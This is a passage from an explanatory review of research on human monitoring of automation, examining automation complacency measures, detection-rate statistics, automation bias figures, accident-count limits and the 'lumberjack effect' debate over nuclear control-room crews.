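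Defenders of the warning can also reply to results like these that questionnaires measure trust poorly and behaviour reveals it better. People fill in the form after the work is over, and their answers may reflect what they think a responsible operator should say. Ranes and colleagues themselves warn that relying solely on questionnaires can misrepresent how much operators trust a machine. An earlier review by Ranes and others rated behavioural measures the best available for aeromedical work.

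The complaint is partly justified, because real relations are harder to detect with a questionnaire whose items correlate weakly with one another. In the online survey, the items that the 1993 scale groups under "trust" had an internal consistency of 0.38, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. If a gaze study used a trust measure with a reliability of 0.38 and a measure of looking with a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of −0.4 would appear as about −0.22. A researcher would need around 160 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than most monitoring experiments have had.

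But inconsistent questionnaires can't explain all the weak results. In the same survey, the scale for a general tendency to trust machines had an internal consistency of 0.89, and the scale for intended monitoring had 0.82. Correcting for measurement error strengthens the correlation between the two scales only from −0.15 to about −0.18. The defenders could fairly object that consistent questions may still measure the wrong thing, but that objection could be used to explain away any disappointing result.

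Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Ranes and colleagues call reliance, delegation and compliance behavioural indicators of trust. By that definition, their results show that aviators' answers fail to capture their real trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so by their definition the same results mean that trust did not predict what the aviators did. They prefer to separate the two because other things also affect behaviour, including workload and people's confidence in their own skill. A busy pilot, for example, may hand over a task to automation he does not trust.

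The confusion is worse when the behaviour is how often someone looks. Hergeth and colleagues hoped that, with refinement, researchers could infer drivers' trust from their gaze, and in 2019 Lu and Sarter presented eye tracking as a way to infer trust in automation. This could be useful in a car that has to estimate what its driver expects of it. But a researcher who counts infrequent looking as high trust can't then use that looking as evidence that high trust causes it. No observation could count against the claim, because every driver who rarely looks would have high trust by definition.

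Definitions of complacency can contain the same circular reasoning. The Army researchers equate complacency with placing too much trust in a system. UXmatters separates trust, an attitude, from complacency, a behaviour, but then defines complacency as checking a system less because one believes it doesn't need the checks. Under that definition, a nurse who checks a pump too seldom because she has eleven patients is not complacent, however many faults she misses. The claim that complacency requires trust is then true by definition, without any evidence from observing nurses. It therefore helps to define complacency only by how much people monitor, and to leave the reasons open.

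Behaviour can still measure trust if it is not the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. For instance, participants could bet small sums before each session on how many of the next ten faults the aid will catch. They would have a reason to bet what they believe, and the researchers could compare the bets directly with the aid's record. Someone who bets that it will catch all ten when it usually catches seven is overtrusting it. The researchers could then track the participants' eyes. If those whose bets overestimated the aid watched it as closely as everyone else, it would be hard to keep blaming overtrust for missed failures.

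## Whether the reported failure rates are inflated

People who warn about automation often quote the finding from the 1993 three-task experiment that participants whose aid had constant reliability detected only 33% of its failures. That figure counts only failures of the aid, so person and machine together missed far fewer than two thirds of all problems. It is also a poor guide to how often pilots or nurses miss problems, because their machines fail much less often than the aid in the experiment did.

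### What the 33% is a share of

Out of every 1,000 malfunctions, the better of the constant aids that Parasuraman and colleagues used caught 875 and left 125 for the person. Someone who notices 33% of those catches another 41, so person and aid together catch 916, or about 92%:

0.875 + 0.125 × 0.33 ≈ 0.92.

The 33% is an average over people with this aid and people whose aid caught only 56.25% of malfunctions. At that same detection rate, a person with the worse aid would bring the total caught to about 71%. A person who notices a third of the aid's failures could therefore be in a team that misses 8% or 29% of malfunctions, depending on the aid.

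The same calculation narrows the gap between the experiment's two main groups. The constant aids, taken together, caught about 72% of malfunctions, and so did the varying aid. Adding the malfunctions that people noticed when the aid failed brings the total to about 81% with a constant aid and 95% with a varying one. The difference is 14 points, compared with 49 points when researchers count only the automation failures. The smaller gap is still a serious loss, because people with a constant aid missed almost four times as many malfunctions.

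Whether 92% is a good result depends on how many malfunctions people would catch without an aid while also tracking the target and managing the fuel. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, argued that researchers should judge the person and the aid together because they share the task. They gave 65 engineering students a newer version of the same simulation. For comparison, thirteen watched the gauges unaided. The others had a red light that signalled most malfunctions, but they still had to find the faulty gauge and press the right key. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes the students with the light responded to every alarm.

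| Malfunctions that the alarm signalled | Unsignalled malfunctions that people caught | Estimated total caught |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 75% | 92% |
| 75% | 71% | 93% |
| 87.5% | 58% | 95% |
| 93.75% | 51% | 97% |

As the alarm gets better, people appear to get worse at catching the malfunctions it misses, but fewer malfunctions go unnoticed overall. All four groups with an alarm caught more malfunctions in total than the unaided group. Publishing only the middle column could make the best alarm look like the most dangerous one.

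The total leaves out effort, though. Students with the worst alarm spent as much time looking at the gauges as students with no alarm, so they got their 92% without saving any attention. The students with the best alarms didn't overrate them. Those with the 93.75% alarm estimated its reliability at about 87% on average, so overestimating it doesn't explain why they looked at the gauges less than the others did.

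An aid can also make the overall result worse. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for system faults. When busy, pilots without an aid caught 92% of the faults, those whose aid missed three faults in ten caught 58%, and those whose aid missed only one in ten but gave three false alarms caught 42%. These percentages include faults that the aid signalled, so the low figures don't come from counting only the aid's failures.

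The worked sum does not hold here because it assumes that people act on every alarm. After an alert, pilots with the aid prone to false alarms took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges, while pilots with a perfect aid took 4.5 seconds. A fault lasted only 30 seconds. Much of the first group's poor result therefore came from relying on the aid too little, which is the opposite of the overtrust that the warning is about.

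Each group had only about ten pilots, so the percentages are rough, and both imperfect aids were right only 60% of the time. According to Onnasch and colleagues, a 2007 analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon found that people working with automation did better as its reliability rose, but did worse than people working alone when reliability was below about 70%. The better of the 1993 aids was well above that threshold and the worse one was below it, so the same 33% could occur with an aid worth having or with one that should be switched off.

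### Aids that fail every five minutes

The more reliable aid in the 1993 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. No airline would keep an instrument that failed this often, but experimenters build such aids because they need enough failures to measure how often people detect them. To estimate a detection rate of about 33% to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs around 85 automation failures, which this aid produced in about seven hours of testing. If it had missed only one malfunction in 1,000, producing 85 failures would have taken almost 900 hours.

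Critics are right that laboratory results overstate how many malfunctions people and a better machine would miss together. If an aid misses one malfunction in 1,000 and its user never notices the ones it misses, 0.1% go undetected, compared with 8% with the better aid from 1993.

Defenders of the warnings reply that people are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. Research on visual search supports this. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, because people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner.

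The evidence from automation is less clear. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose, and people also did badly when automation failed only once in a session. The fall from 75% to 51% in the table is in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. With the best alarm, each student faced only three unsignalled malfunctions, and the group caught 20 of the 39 in total. Even if those 39 were independent, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%.

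Foroughi and colleagues found that detection hardly changed with a display's reliability. This is weak evidence against the defenders' reply, because each participant watched all three displays. The least reliable display kept failing, so participants had recent reminders that automation goes wrong even when they looked at the most reliable one. The experiment shows little about people who work for months with only reliable machines.

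Both sides can be right, because people may notice a smaller share of failures and still miss fewer in total. Suppose a hospital replaces an aid that misses 12.5% of malfunctions with one that misses 1%. Even if staff stop checking altogether, at most 1% of malfunctions go unnoticed. With the old aid, staff would have to catch 92% of the malfunctions it missed to do as well. A better aid can therefore make up for a large drop in human attention, provided that a miss does no more harm than before. That may not hold, because engineers remove the common faults first, and those that remain may be the hardest to recognise or recover from.

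When malfunctions are rare, false alarms can also outnumber true ones, and many of these experiments left false alarms out. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of its checks on a healthy pump. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, the alarm gives about ten false alerts for each true one. Wickens and colleagues note that designers usually set alarms to give false alerts rather than miss events. A nurse on a ward full of such alarms may resemble the drone pilots who had learned to doubt their aid more than the students whose alarm's only errors were failures to sound. Her managers might then see missed faults, suspect overtrust and tell her to be more sceptical of the alarm, which would slow her response to true alerts.

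### Forty-nine points or 149%

The detection rates, 82% and 33%, differ by 49 percentage points. Writers have also reported this gap as a "149% difference", because 49 is about 149% of 33. The arithmetic is correct, but a writer could also divide 49 by 82 and say that the constant aid cut detection by 60%, or compare the miss rates, 67% and 18%, and say that it multiplied misses by 3.7.

None of these figures shows how many malfunctions are involved. The next table covers three aids and assumes that people catch either 82% or 33% of each aid's failures.

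| Malfunctions that the aid misses | Unnoticed per 100,000, if people catch 82% | Unnoticed per 100,000, if people catch 33% | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2,250 | 8,375 | 6,125 |
| 1% | 180 | 670 | 490 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 67 | 49 |

Poor monitoring multiplies misses by 3.7 in every row, but the number of extra misses falls from 6,125 to 49. Someone who knows only the ratio can't tell whether monitoring deserves more money than, say, staffing. The ratio is still useful to a trainer comparing two ways of teaching people to monitor, who may not care about the aid. To judge a claim about danger, the reader needs the last column and some idea of how much harm each miss does. Forty-nine unnoticed failures would be a nuisance in a reading lamp but would justify a great deal of checking in a heart pump.

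### Rates of automation bias

Studies of automation bias usually measure how often people follow wrong advice, so their rates often apply only to cases where the advice is wrong. Two widely circulated figures come from a 2012 review of 74 studies by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which focused on health care. Clinicians overrode their own correct decisions in favour of wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 44%.

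The 26% is a relative increase, and it applies only to cases in which the advice is wrong. In a hypothetical example, doctors working alone make the wrong decision in 20 cases out of 100, and wrong advice raises this to about 25. If the advice is wrong in one case out of ten, it adds about half an error per 100 cases. If correct advice in the other nine tenths lowers the error rate from 20 to 15 per 100, it prevents four and a half errors. The aid biases these doctors, but they still make about four fewer errors per 100 cases with it than without it. If the advice were wrong half the time, they would gain almost nothing.

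The meaning of the 6% to 11% range depends on whether it is a share of all decisions or only of those where the advice was wrong. Suppose an experimenter makes the advice wrong in 30% of cases, and 6% of all decisions change from right to wrong. People then gave up a correct answer in a fifth of the cases with wrong advice. If they behaved the same way with an aid that was wrong only 3% of the time, 0.6% of all decisions would change from right to wrong. A failure rate reported as a share of all decisions therefore depends heavily on how often the experimenter made the advice wrong.

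An unaided comparison matters as much here as it does for monitoring, because some doctors who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. A raw count of wrong answers includes those mistakes along with the ones the advice caused. Asking doctors for a decision both before and after the advice separates the two, so the figure for overridden decisions is better evidence of bias. However, someone who has just written down an answer may defend it more firmly than someone who sees the advice first.

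Pooled figures also depend on which studies researchers publish. In an experiment with 20 people who get wrong advice and 20 who get none, the two groups' error rates have to differ by about 30 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 15 points, only experiments that happen to find about twice that difference will reach significance. A journal that published only significant results would then publish exaggerated effects, even if every experimenter was honest. Reviewers can look for signs of this by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies with modest results had stayed unpublished.

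Researchers in this field do publish some null results. Thackray and Touchstone reported one, and Onnasch and colleagues reported a difference between alarms that was not statistically significant. These two examples don't show how many other null results went unpublished, but they suggest some caution about treating the largest published gap, 33% against 82%, as typical.

### What accident counts leave out

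Laboratory rates at least have a known denominator, the number of failures, whereas claims about accidents often begin with someone's opinion of the cause. In a survey of 100 experienced airline captains that Wiener cited in 1981, more than half named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. Most captains know about other people's accidents from reports and conversation, so the survey partly measures how popular the explanation was.

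The term "complacency" was also broad. In a passage from Wiener's paper quoted by Aerossurance, complacency leads to hurried checklists, poorly watched instruments, shortcuts and bad judgement, and its causes include experience, training and knowledge. Almost all accidents involve at least one of these, so a captain using that description could reasonably have found complacency nearly everywhere.

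In 1999 Ken Funk and colleagues compiled evidence on many complaints about cockpit automation from accident reports, research and expert opinion. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* cites their finding that complacency was among the top five factors in accidents involving automated aircraft. This is more careful than a survey of captains, but a ranking depends on how finely the analysts divide the factors. If 40 reports attribute accidents to design and 20 to complacency, complacency ranks second, but it ranks first if the analysts split design into displays, controls, alarms and autopilot modes, with ten reports each.

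British rail investigators have often cited complacency in accidents where there was no automation to overtrust. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005 and identified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance cautions that this figure depends on investigators applying the categories accurately and consistently, and that the word may have been a convenient label. When the branch examined ten near misses from 2015 onwards in detail, it concluded that a better perception of risk might have prevented five of them. It also found that in more than half of the incidents in its wider analysis, site conditions had changed from those in the safety plan, which "complacency" would be an unhelpful way to describe.

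Knowing the outcome makes this kind of labelling easier. An investigator who knows that a ship ran aground can pick out the one reading that would have saved it, but the officer had it among hundreds of others and no reason yet to single it out. *Perspectives on Human Error* gives an example from 1947, in which investigators had blamed military aircraft accidents on pilot error. They could show that the aircraft was flyable, that other pilots flew it successfully and that the necessary information had been available. The pilot seemed to be the cause because he was the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied how pilots read the instruments and worked the controls, and found features of the cockpit that systematically led pilots into the mistakes.

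Even if investigators labeled every accident fairly, the labels would not show that poor monitoring causes accidents, because investigators rarely examine uneventful flights. Suppose there are ten accidents in a million flights, and the crew monitored the automation poorly in eight of the ten. The accident reports would be the same however often crews monitor poorly on flights in general. If they do so on 80% of all flights, the accident rate is ten per million whether they monitor well or poorly. If they do so on only 20%, the rate is 40 per million on those flights and 2.5 per million on the others, a sixteenfold difference.

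Flight recorders cover ordinary flights as well as disastrous ones, so analysts can use them to compare the two and supply some of the missing data. Aerossurance mentions a National Business Aviation Association report in which recorded flight data showed that business pilots often skipped the full check of their flight controls before take-off. The recordings don't show why they skipped it, so "complacency" was again somebody's interpretation.

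Accident counts can also understate the role of poor monitoring. An investigator who finds a broken part may never ask who was watching it, and a crew that notices a failure late but recovers may not report anything. The flights missing from these counts are therefore no reason to assume that poor monitoring contributes little.

### Is complacency an explanation at all?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went beyond the complaint about counting in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), which used automation-induced complacency as its main example of an idea that sounds scientific but works like everyday talk. They repeated the familiar charge that such ideas only swap one label for another, and also argued that no observation can refute them and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

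Suppose an investigator says that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, and her only evidence of complacency is that he missed the warning. The label explains nothing, and no pilot who missed a warning could prove her wrong. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), also by Dekker, extends this criticism to Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Dekker cites John Flach, who had warned 15 years before that model appeared that such explanations are circular.

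In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as useful scientific ideas supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance. For instance, a researcher might find that two pilots fly equally well although one is near the limit of what he can handle. They also rejected the claim that these ideas are unfalsifiable.

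That reply answers the charge of circular reasoning well for workload, which a researcher can raise by adding a task before anyone has made a mistake. It helps less with complacency, which is not one of the three ideas it covers. Measuring trust doesn't solve this problem either, because it doesn't measure how well people monitor the automation.

The experiments provide a better defence against Dekker and Hollnagel's charge that nothing can refute complacency. Thackray and Touchstone's prediction failed, so evidence could count against the idea. A critic might call the appeal to competing tasks an excuse, but the experiment with the gauges alone had tested that explanation and could have refuted it. The charge is therefore wrong about the laboratory hypothesis, but largely right about the word "complacency" as many accident reports use it.

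They proposed describing characteristics of people's performance instead of inferring uncertain states of mind. A report would then state that an officer went six hours without comparing two position receivers, which another investigator can verify, and leave out what he felt about them. Joost de Winter suggested in 2014 that researchers could keep the disputed terms if they treated them as names for particular measurements. Dekker objected that using the terms always implies that they represent something in the world beyond the measurement.

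De Winter's suggestion would make the 33% much less alarming. It would be the share of brief gauge faults that people caught when a steady aid had missed them and they had two other tasks to do by hand. Anyone citing it as evidence of how often pilots overlook failures would first have to show that a cockpit resembles that task. The charge of stretching an idea too far applies to those who skip that step.

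## Whether the laboratory results hold for expert operators

Unlike students at a flight simulation, nuclear plant operators have years of training, work in crews, follow written procedures and know how the plant usually behaves, all of which could affect how well they monitor. The earlier experiments with pilots and air traffic controllers suggest that experts miss failures too, but the main dispute about experts concerns a different claim, called the lumberjack effect after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the harder they fall." According to this claim, more automation helps people more while it works and hurts them more when it fails.

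"More automation" here means the machine does more of the task, not that it is more reliable. A hospital computer that chooses and gives drugs by itself is more automated than one that only sounds an alarm, but it may fail more often. If the claim is right, designers could protect people by leaving them more of the work, however reliable the machine is.

### Eighteen experiments, mostly with students

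In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages at which a machine can help. In a hospital, it can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and carry the treatment out, as a drug pump does. It can also do more or less at each stage. A system that lists several treatments leaves more to the doctor than one that picks a treatment and starts it unless she objects.

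Onnasch and her co-authors gave a system a higher rank if it did more at the same stage, reached a later stage, or both. The ranks don't show how far apart two systems are, so they can't establish that one is twice as automated as another. The method also can't rank a system that does most of the diagnosis and little of the treatment against one that does the reverse, though none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

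Few of the original experimenters had published effect sizes, so the team ranked the results as well. Two systems got different ranks if people did significantly better with one than with the other, and otherwise they tied. For each experiment, the team then used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, to calculate how closely the two rankings agreed.

| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
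|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit while the automation works is clear, but the other three results are less certain. The team used one-sided tests, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction. That is defensible when researchers make the prediction in advance, but none of the three results would be statistically significant with ordinary two-sided tests.

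The figure of −0.34 also doesn't mean that performance fell by a third. After a breakdown, people with more automation did worse in five of the nine experiments and better in one, while the other three showed essentially no relation. Because the team ranked results by statistical significance, an experiment too small to detect a real loss counted the same as a large one that found none.

The result for situation awareness partly repeats the results for performance, because the team measured awareness both by directly testing what people knew and by counting errors such as following wrong advice.

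The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the more automated system chose an action and the less automated one only helped people understand the situation. The average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments had measured that performance, and both came from the Berlin group that ran the spacecraft simulation. The team recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern, but two experiments from one group are weak support for advice to designers of power stations.

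The evidence about experts is even thinner. Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments, and the meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off. But *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) shows that only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation broke down. It found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. A single experiment can't establish whether the trade-off is the same for experts as for students.

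### Eight crews in a nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson had helped develop the sampling model for the flight simulation. He and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, looked for the lumberjack effect among people doing something close to their real jobs. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which imitates a whole nuclear plant and its control room. The data were from 2002, and the original researchers had not designed the experiment to test for the lumberjack effect.

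Eight crews of three licensed operators worked through four scenarios each, one at a manual level and one at each of three increasing degrees of automation. A computerised system helped them follow the plant's written procedures.

Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, so the procedure system could not move to the next step. The operators were supposed to shut a separate block valve.

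A new disturbance, such as a leak or a pump stopping, then reactivated the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown did so again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.

Jamieson and Skraaning found no reliable difference between crews with more and less automation in how fast or how well they dealt with the stuck valve, or in their workload. The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation will cope worse and have less situation awareness, but situation awareness rose with the degree of automation.

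Two other studies from the same research programme had similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in a French nuclear simulator in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without any detectable loss when something failed. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help with failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm from high automation was absent.

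### Five objections to the nuclear study

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) quickly defended the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed a study of professionals but gave five reasons why this one could not support such a strong conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their scepticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and defended the study again in 2024.

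Wickens and colleagues objected that the crews faced a plant malfunction, a stuck valve, rather than an automation failure. The lumberjack effect is about an aid that stops working or gives bad advice, and the procedure system made no error. An aid that helps people handle malfunctions may help more when it does more.

Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, agreed with the other four objections but not with this one. She thought the stuck valve was typical of many real automation failures, which is reasonable because the system could not continue and the crew had to find a solution. But when a system stops, people have a sign that something is wrong. These crews never had an aid that recommended the wrong step with no sign of uncertainty, so the study provides little evidence about overtrust in bad advice.

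The finding on situation awareness contradicts the lumberjack effect most directly, but it is also the weakest. After each scenario, the operators rated how important each of eight plant readings had been, and the researchers scored whether these ratings agreed with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

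Jamieson and Skraaning countered that the 2014 meta-analysis had also accepted very indirect measures of awareness. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make their own questionnaire a better measure. They later explained that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking measure that had agreed moderately well with an established test of awareness. That agreement supports the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire. The safest conclusion is that the experiment doesn't show whether operators' awareness of the plant rose or fell.

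Endsley also criticized the result because the confidence intervals for the four degrees of automation overlapped, but Jamieson and Skraaning had the better argument on this point. Those intervals include differences between crews, which drop out when researchers compare each crew with itself.

The operators' opinions fit the lumberjack effect well. With more automation, they rated their cooperation with the system as worse and reported more of the difficulties of being out of the loop. Both effects were large. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. The reply in 2024 was that the lumberjack effect does not predict how people feel, and that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system.

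That reply is too hasty, because experienced operators may notice a loss of involvement that can't be detected in the performance of only eight crews, which varies too much. Still, the ratings don't fit well with the warning about overtrust, that people fail to realise how little they are watching. Operators who notice that they are less involved can make an extra effort, as the tired participants in the spacecraft simulation seem to have done. That could explain why the ratings got worse but performance did not.

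Eight crews is also a very small sample. A comparison between two degrees of automation would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference were at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences among crews. Few effects in psychology are that large, so a moderate loss could easily have gone undetected in the original study.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded with a new analysis that added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They put its statistical power at 94% and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This largely answers the objection if the effect is large, but the analysis would have less power to detect a smaller one. A plant manager would learn more from an interval showing how large a loss the data still allow than from either p-value.

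Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged. Researchers can test whether people cope worse with a failure as automation increases without that measure, but they need it to test for a trade-off between routine performance and coping with failures. A system that made no difference to routine work may have changed the operators' job too little to affect how well they handled a failure.

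The French experiment partly fills this gap because it found a benefit in routine operation and no drawback, but most of its participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. Participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. If they all worked at all three levels, the published statistics imply that there were only six participants.

### Can anyone rank the automation of a real plant?

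Jamieson and Skraaning raised a deeper difficulty, which larger experiments would not remove. In the laboratory, an experimenter can switch a single aid from one level of automation to the next, but a nuclear plant runs many automatic devices at once. Some regulate temperature, some prevent dangerous actions, and others switch whole groups of components on or off.

Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a 1998 experiment in which plant experts classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to reproduce the classification by counting how many devices were active, how long they ran and how often people took over from them manually. They could give a scenario almost any rank by changing the formula.

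Airlines have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that wrote policies around a simple scale of automation levels. Several later dropped the scale because pilots can turn on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system separately or in combination. These airlines instead let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

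If nobody can say which of two cockpits is more automated, designers can't use the lumberjack effect to predict in which one pilots will perform worse when the automation fails. The warning about monitoring doesn't depend on such a ranking, because an investigator can ask whether a pilot is watching the automatic throttle without rating how automated the whole cockpit is.

### What counts as a failure of automation

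The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to criticise the experiments more widely. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers an aid that suddenly stops working or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason, as the aid in the gauge experiments did. The broad definition includes any unexpected behaviour, so it puts very different events under one name.

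Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. One was the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced power, as it was designed to do for a landing. Skraaning and Jamieson call this a systemic failure, as distinct from a simple breakdown of the automation itself. The Royal Majesty fits this category too, since an officer who checked only whether the autopilot was working would have found nothing wrong. The third category covers poor design of the interaction with people, such as a mode of operation that the pilot can't easily see.

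Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how well experts monitor automation on the job. Experts may do worse than the gauge experiments suggest, because a plausible but false display is harder to recognise than a pointer in the wrong place. They may also do better, because they can learn when failures are likely. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, noted that experimenters usually present failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the aid fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on the circumstances, and people learned when they would need to step in. An expert who watches closely only in hard conditions could monitor well with far fewer looks.

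In one of 15 commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's article, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed the kinds of failure used in research on automated road vehicles. They found 82 studies that used a breakdown in the interaction between person and machine, typically a hidden change of mode, and only two that used a systemic failure. Skraaning and Jamieson were therefore wrong, at least for road vehicles, to suggest that experimenters almost always use a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation, but they were right that systemic failures have received very little study.

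### Endsley's appeal to accidents

Endsley replied that accidents had already shown the problem extends beyond students in laboratories. She reviewed 26 aviation accidents and incidents in Gawron's collection and judged that 58% involved poor situation awareness or people being out of the loop. By her count, 27% involved confusion about what the automation was doing and 36% involved difficulty directing it. Some events fell into more than one group.

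These cases are good evidence that trained professionals, not only novices, can lose track of what automation is doing, with serious results. But Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether more automation makes performance worse when the automation fails, and a list of accidents can't answer that because it includes no flights with less automation for comparison. It also shares the other weaknesses of accident counts.

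Her stronger point was that the three experiments Jamieson and Skraaning cite as finding no effect were small. One had six participants and another had only three in each condition. In both, people tended to do worse with more automation (p = 0.16 and p = 0.07). The third, by Metzger and Parasuraman, tested 20 air traffic controllers. Their gain from a working aid was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but their loss with an unreliable one was not (p = 0.14).

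None of the three losses is statistically significant alone, but combining their p-values with Fisher's method gives about 0.04. That figure overstates the evidence, since the experiments measured different things and Endsley picked out the trends after the results were known. Still, it shows why recording every non-significant result as zero, as the table does, makes the evidence against the lumberjack effect look stronger than it is. The table also weakens the earlier evidence about controllers, whose loss with an unreliable aid was less certain than the usual summaries imply.

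Endsley also criticised the nuclear study for using the same kind of fault repeatedly, arguing that a crew that had seen one relief valve stick open would hardly be surprised by the next. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution was far from obvious, and that crews found it at different points or not at all. They had also randomised the order of the conditions.

Their reply shows that the task remained difficult, but it doesn't show that the crews were still surprised by the failures. Randomising the order balances the crews' experience across the degrees of automation, but it doesn't make the later faults unexpected. If people deal worst with a first failure, the most useful data come from each crew's first scenario. With eight crews, there are only two first scenarios for each degree of automation.

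Endsley also suggested that the crews had no competing tasks, which would have made monitoring easier. Jamieson and Skraaning called this "grossly incorrect" because the operators had to watch for other deviations in the plant while problems accumulated. Jamieson and Skraaning's account deserves more weight on this point because they knew the simulator, while Endsley was working from a short journal article.

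Endsley thought a clear display might also have protected the crews. NASA lecture slides likewise describe transparency, a design that lets people see what the automation is doing, as a way to reduce the harm from a high degree of automation. If so, a good display could explain the nuclear result without contradicting the lumberjack effect.

Researchers disagree about what evidence would count against the effect. Endsley argues that the effect is probabilistic, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the 2014 version makes a universal prediction, and that its supporters can't save it afterwards by listing conditions under which it may not apply. Both arguments have merit. The effect can be real without appearing in every control room, but designers need to know in advance where it won't appear. Supporters could make their case more convincing by predicting,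 before an experiment, that high automation will harm the performance of crews using one display but not those using another.

### What a better test would need

By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer on methods than on the lumberjack effect. In their 2024 rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson observed that none of the 15 commentaries defended the usual laboratory failures as representative of real ones. Many commentators agreed that experiments need more realistic failures and that researchers should look for them in the records of working plants and aircraft. They still disagreed about how broadly to define a failure and whether existing models of human performance are good enough to guide real designs. Wickens and colleagues had already called the effect's application to real work settings an open issue in 2020.

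Tests with professionals that could settle the matter have been slow to follow. When the Halden researchers wrote the rejoinder, they were studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. They planned to establish whether such failures cause problems at all before looking for remedies.

The number of operators needed for a decisive experiment helps to explain the delay. Suppose researchers want to know how crews respond the first time a procedure system recommends a wrong step. Each crew can be surprised this way only once, so the low-automation and high-automation groups must consist of different crews. The researchers would need 64 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation. With three operators to a crew, that is 384 licensed operators, compared with the 24 who took part in the nuclear study.

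## Monitoring in everyday use: partly automated cars and AI assistants

Millions of drivers and programmers already supervise automation with their own safety or work at stake, whereas it is hard to recruit hundreds of licensed nuclear operators. Researchers who study drivers and programmers don't have to invent a task or give participants a reason to care about it, but they have less control over the conditions because participants choose when to turn the automation on.

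A partly automated car steers within its lane and keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so the system depends on the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

### Drivers look away more

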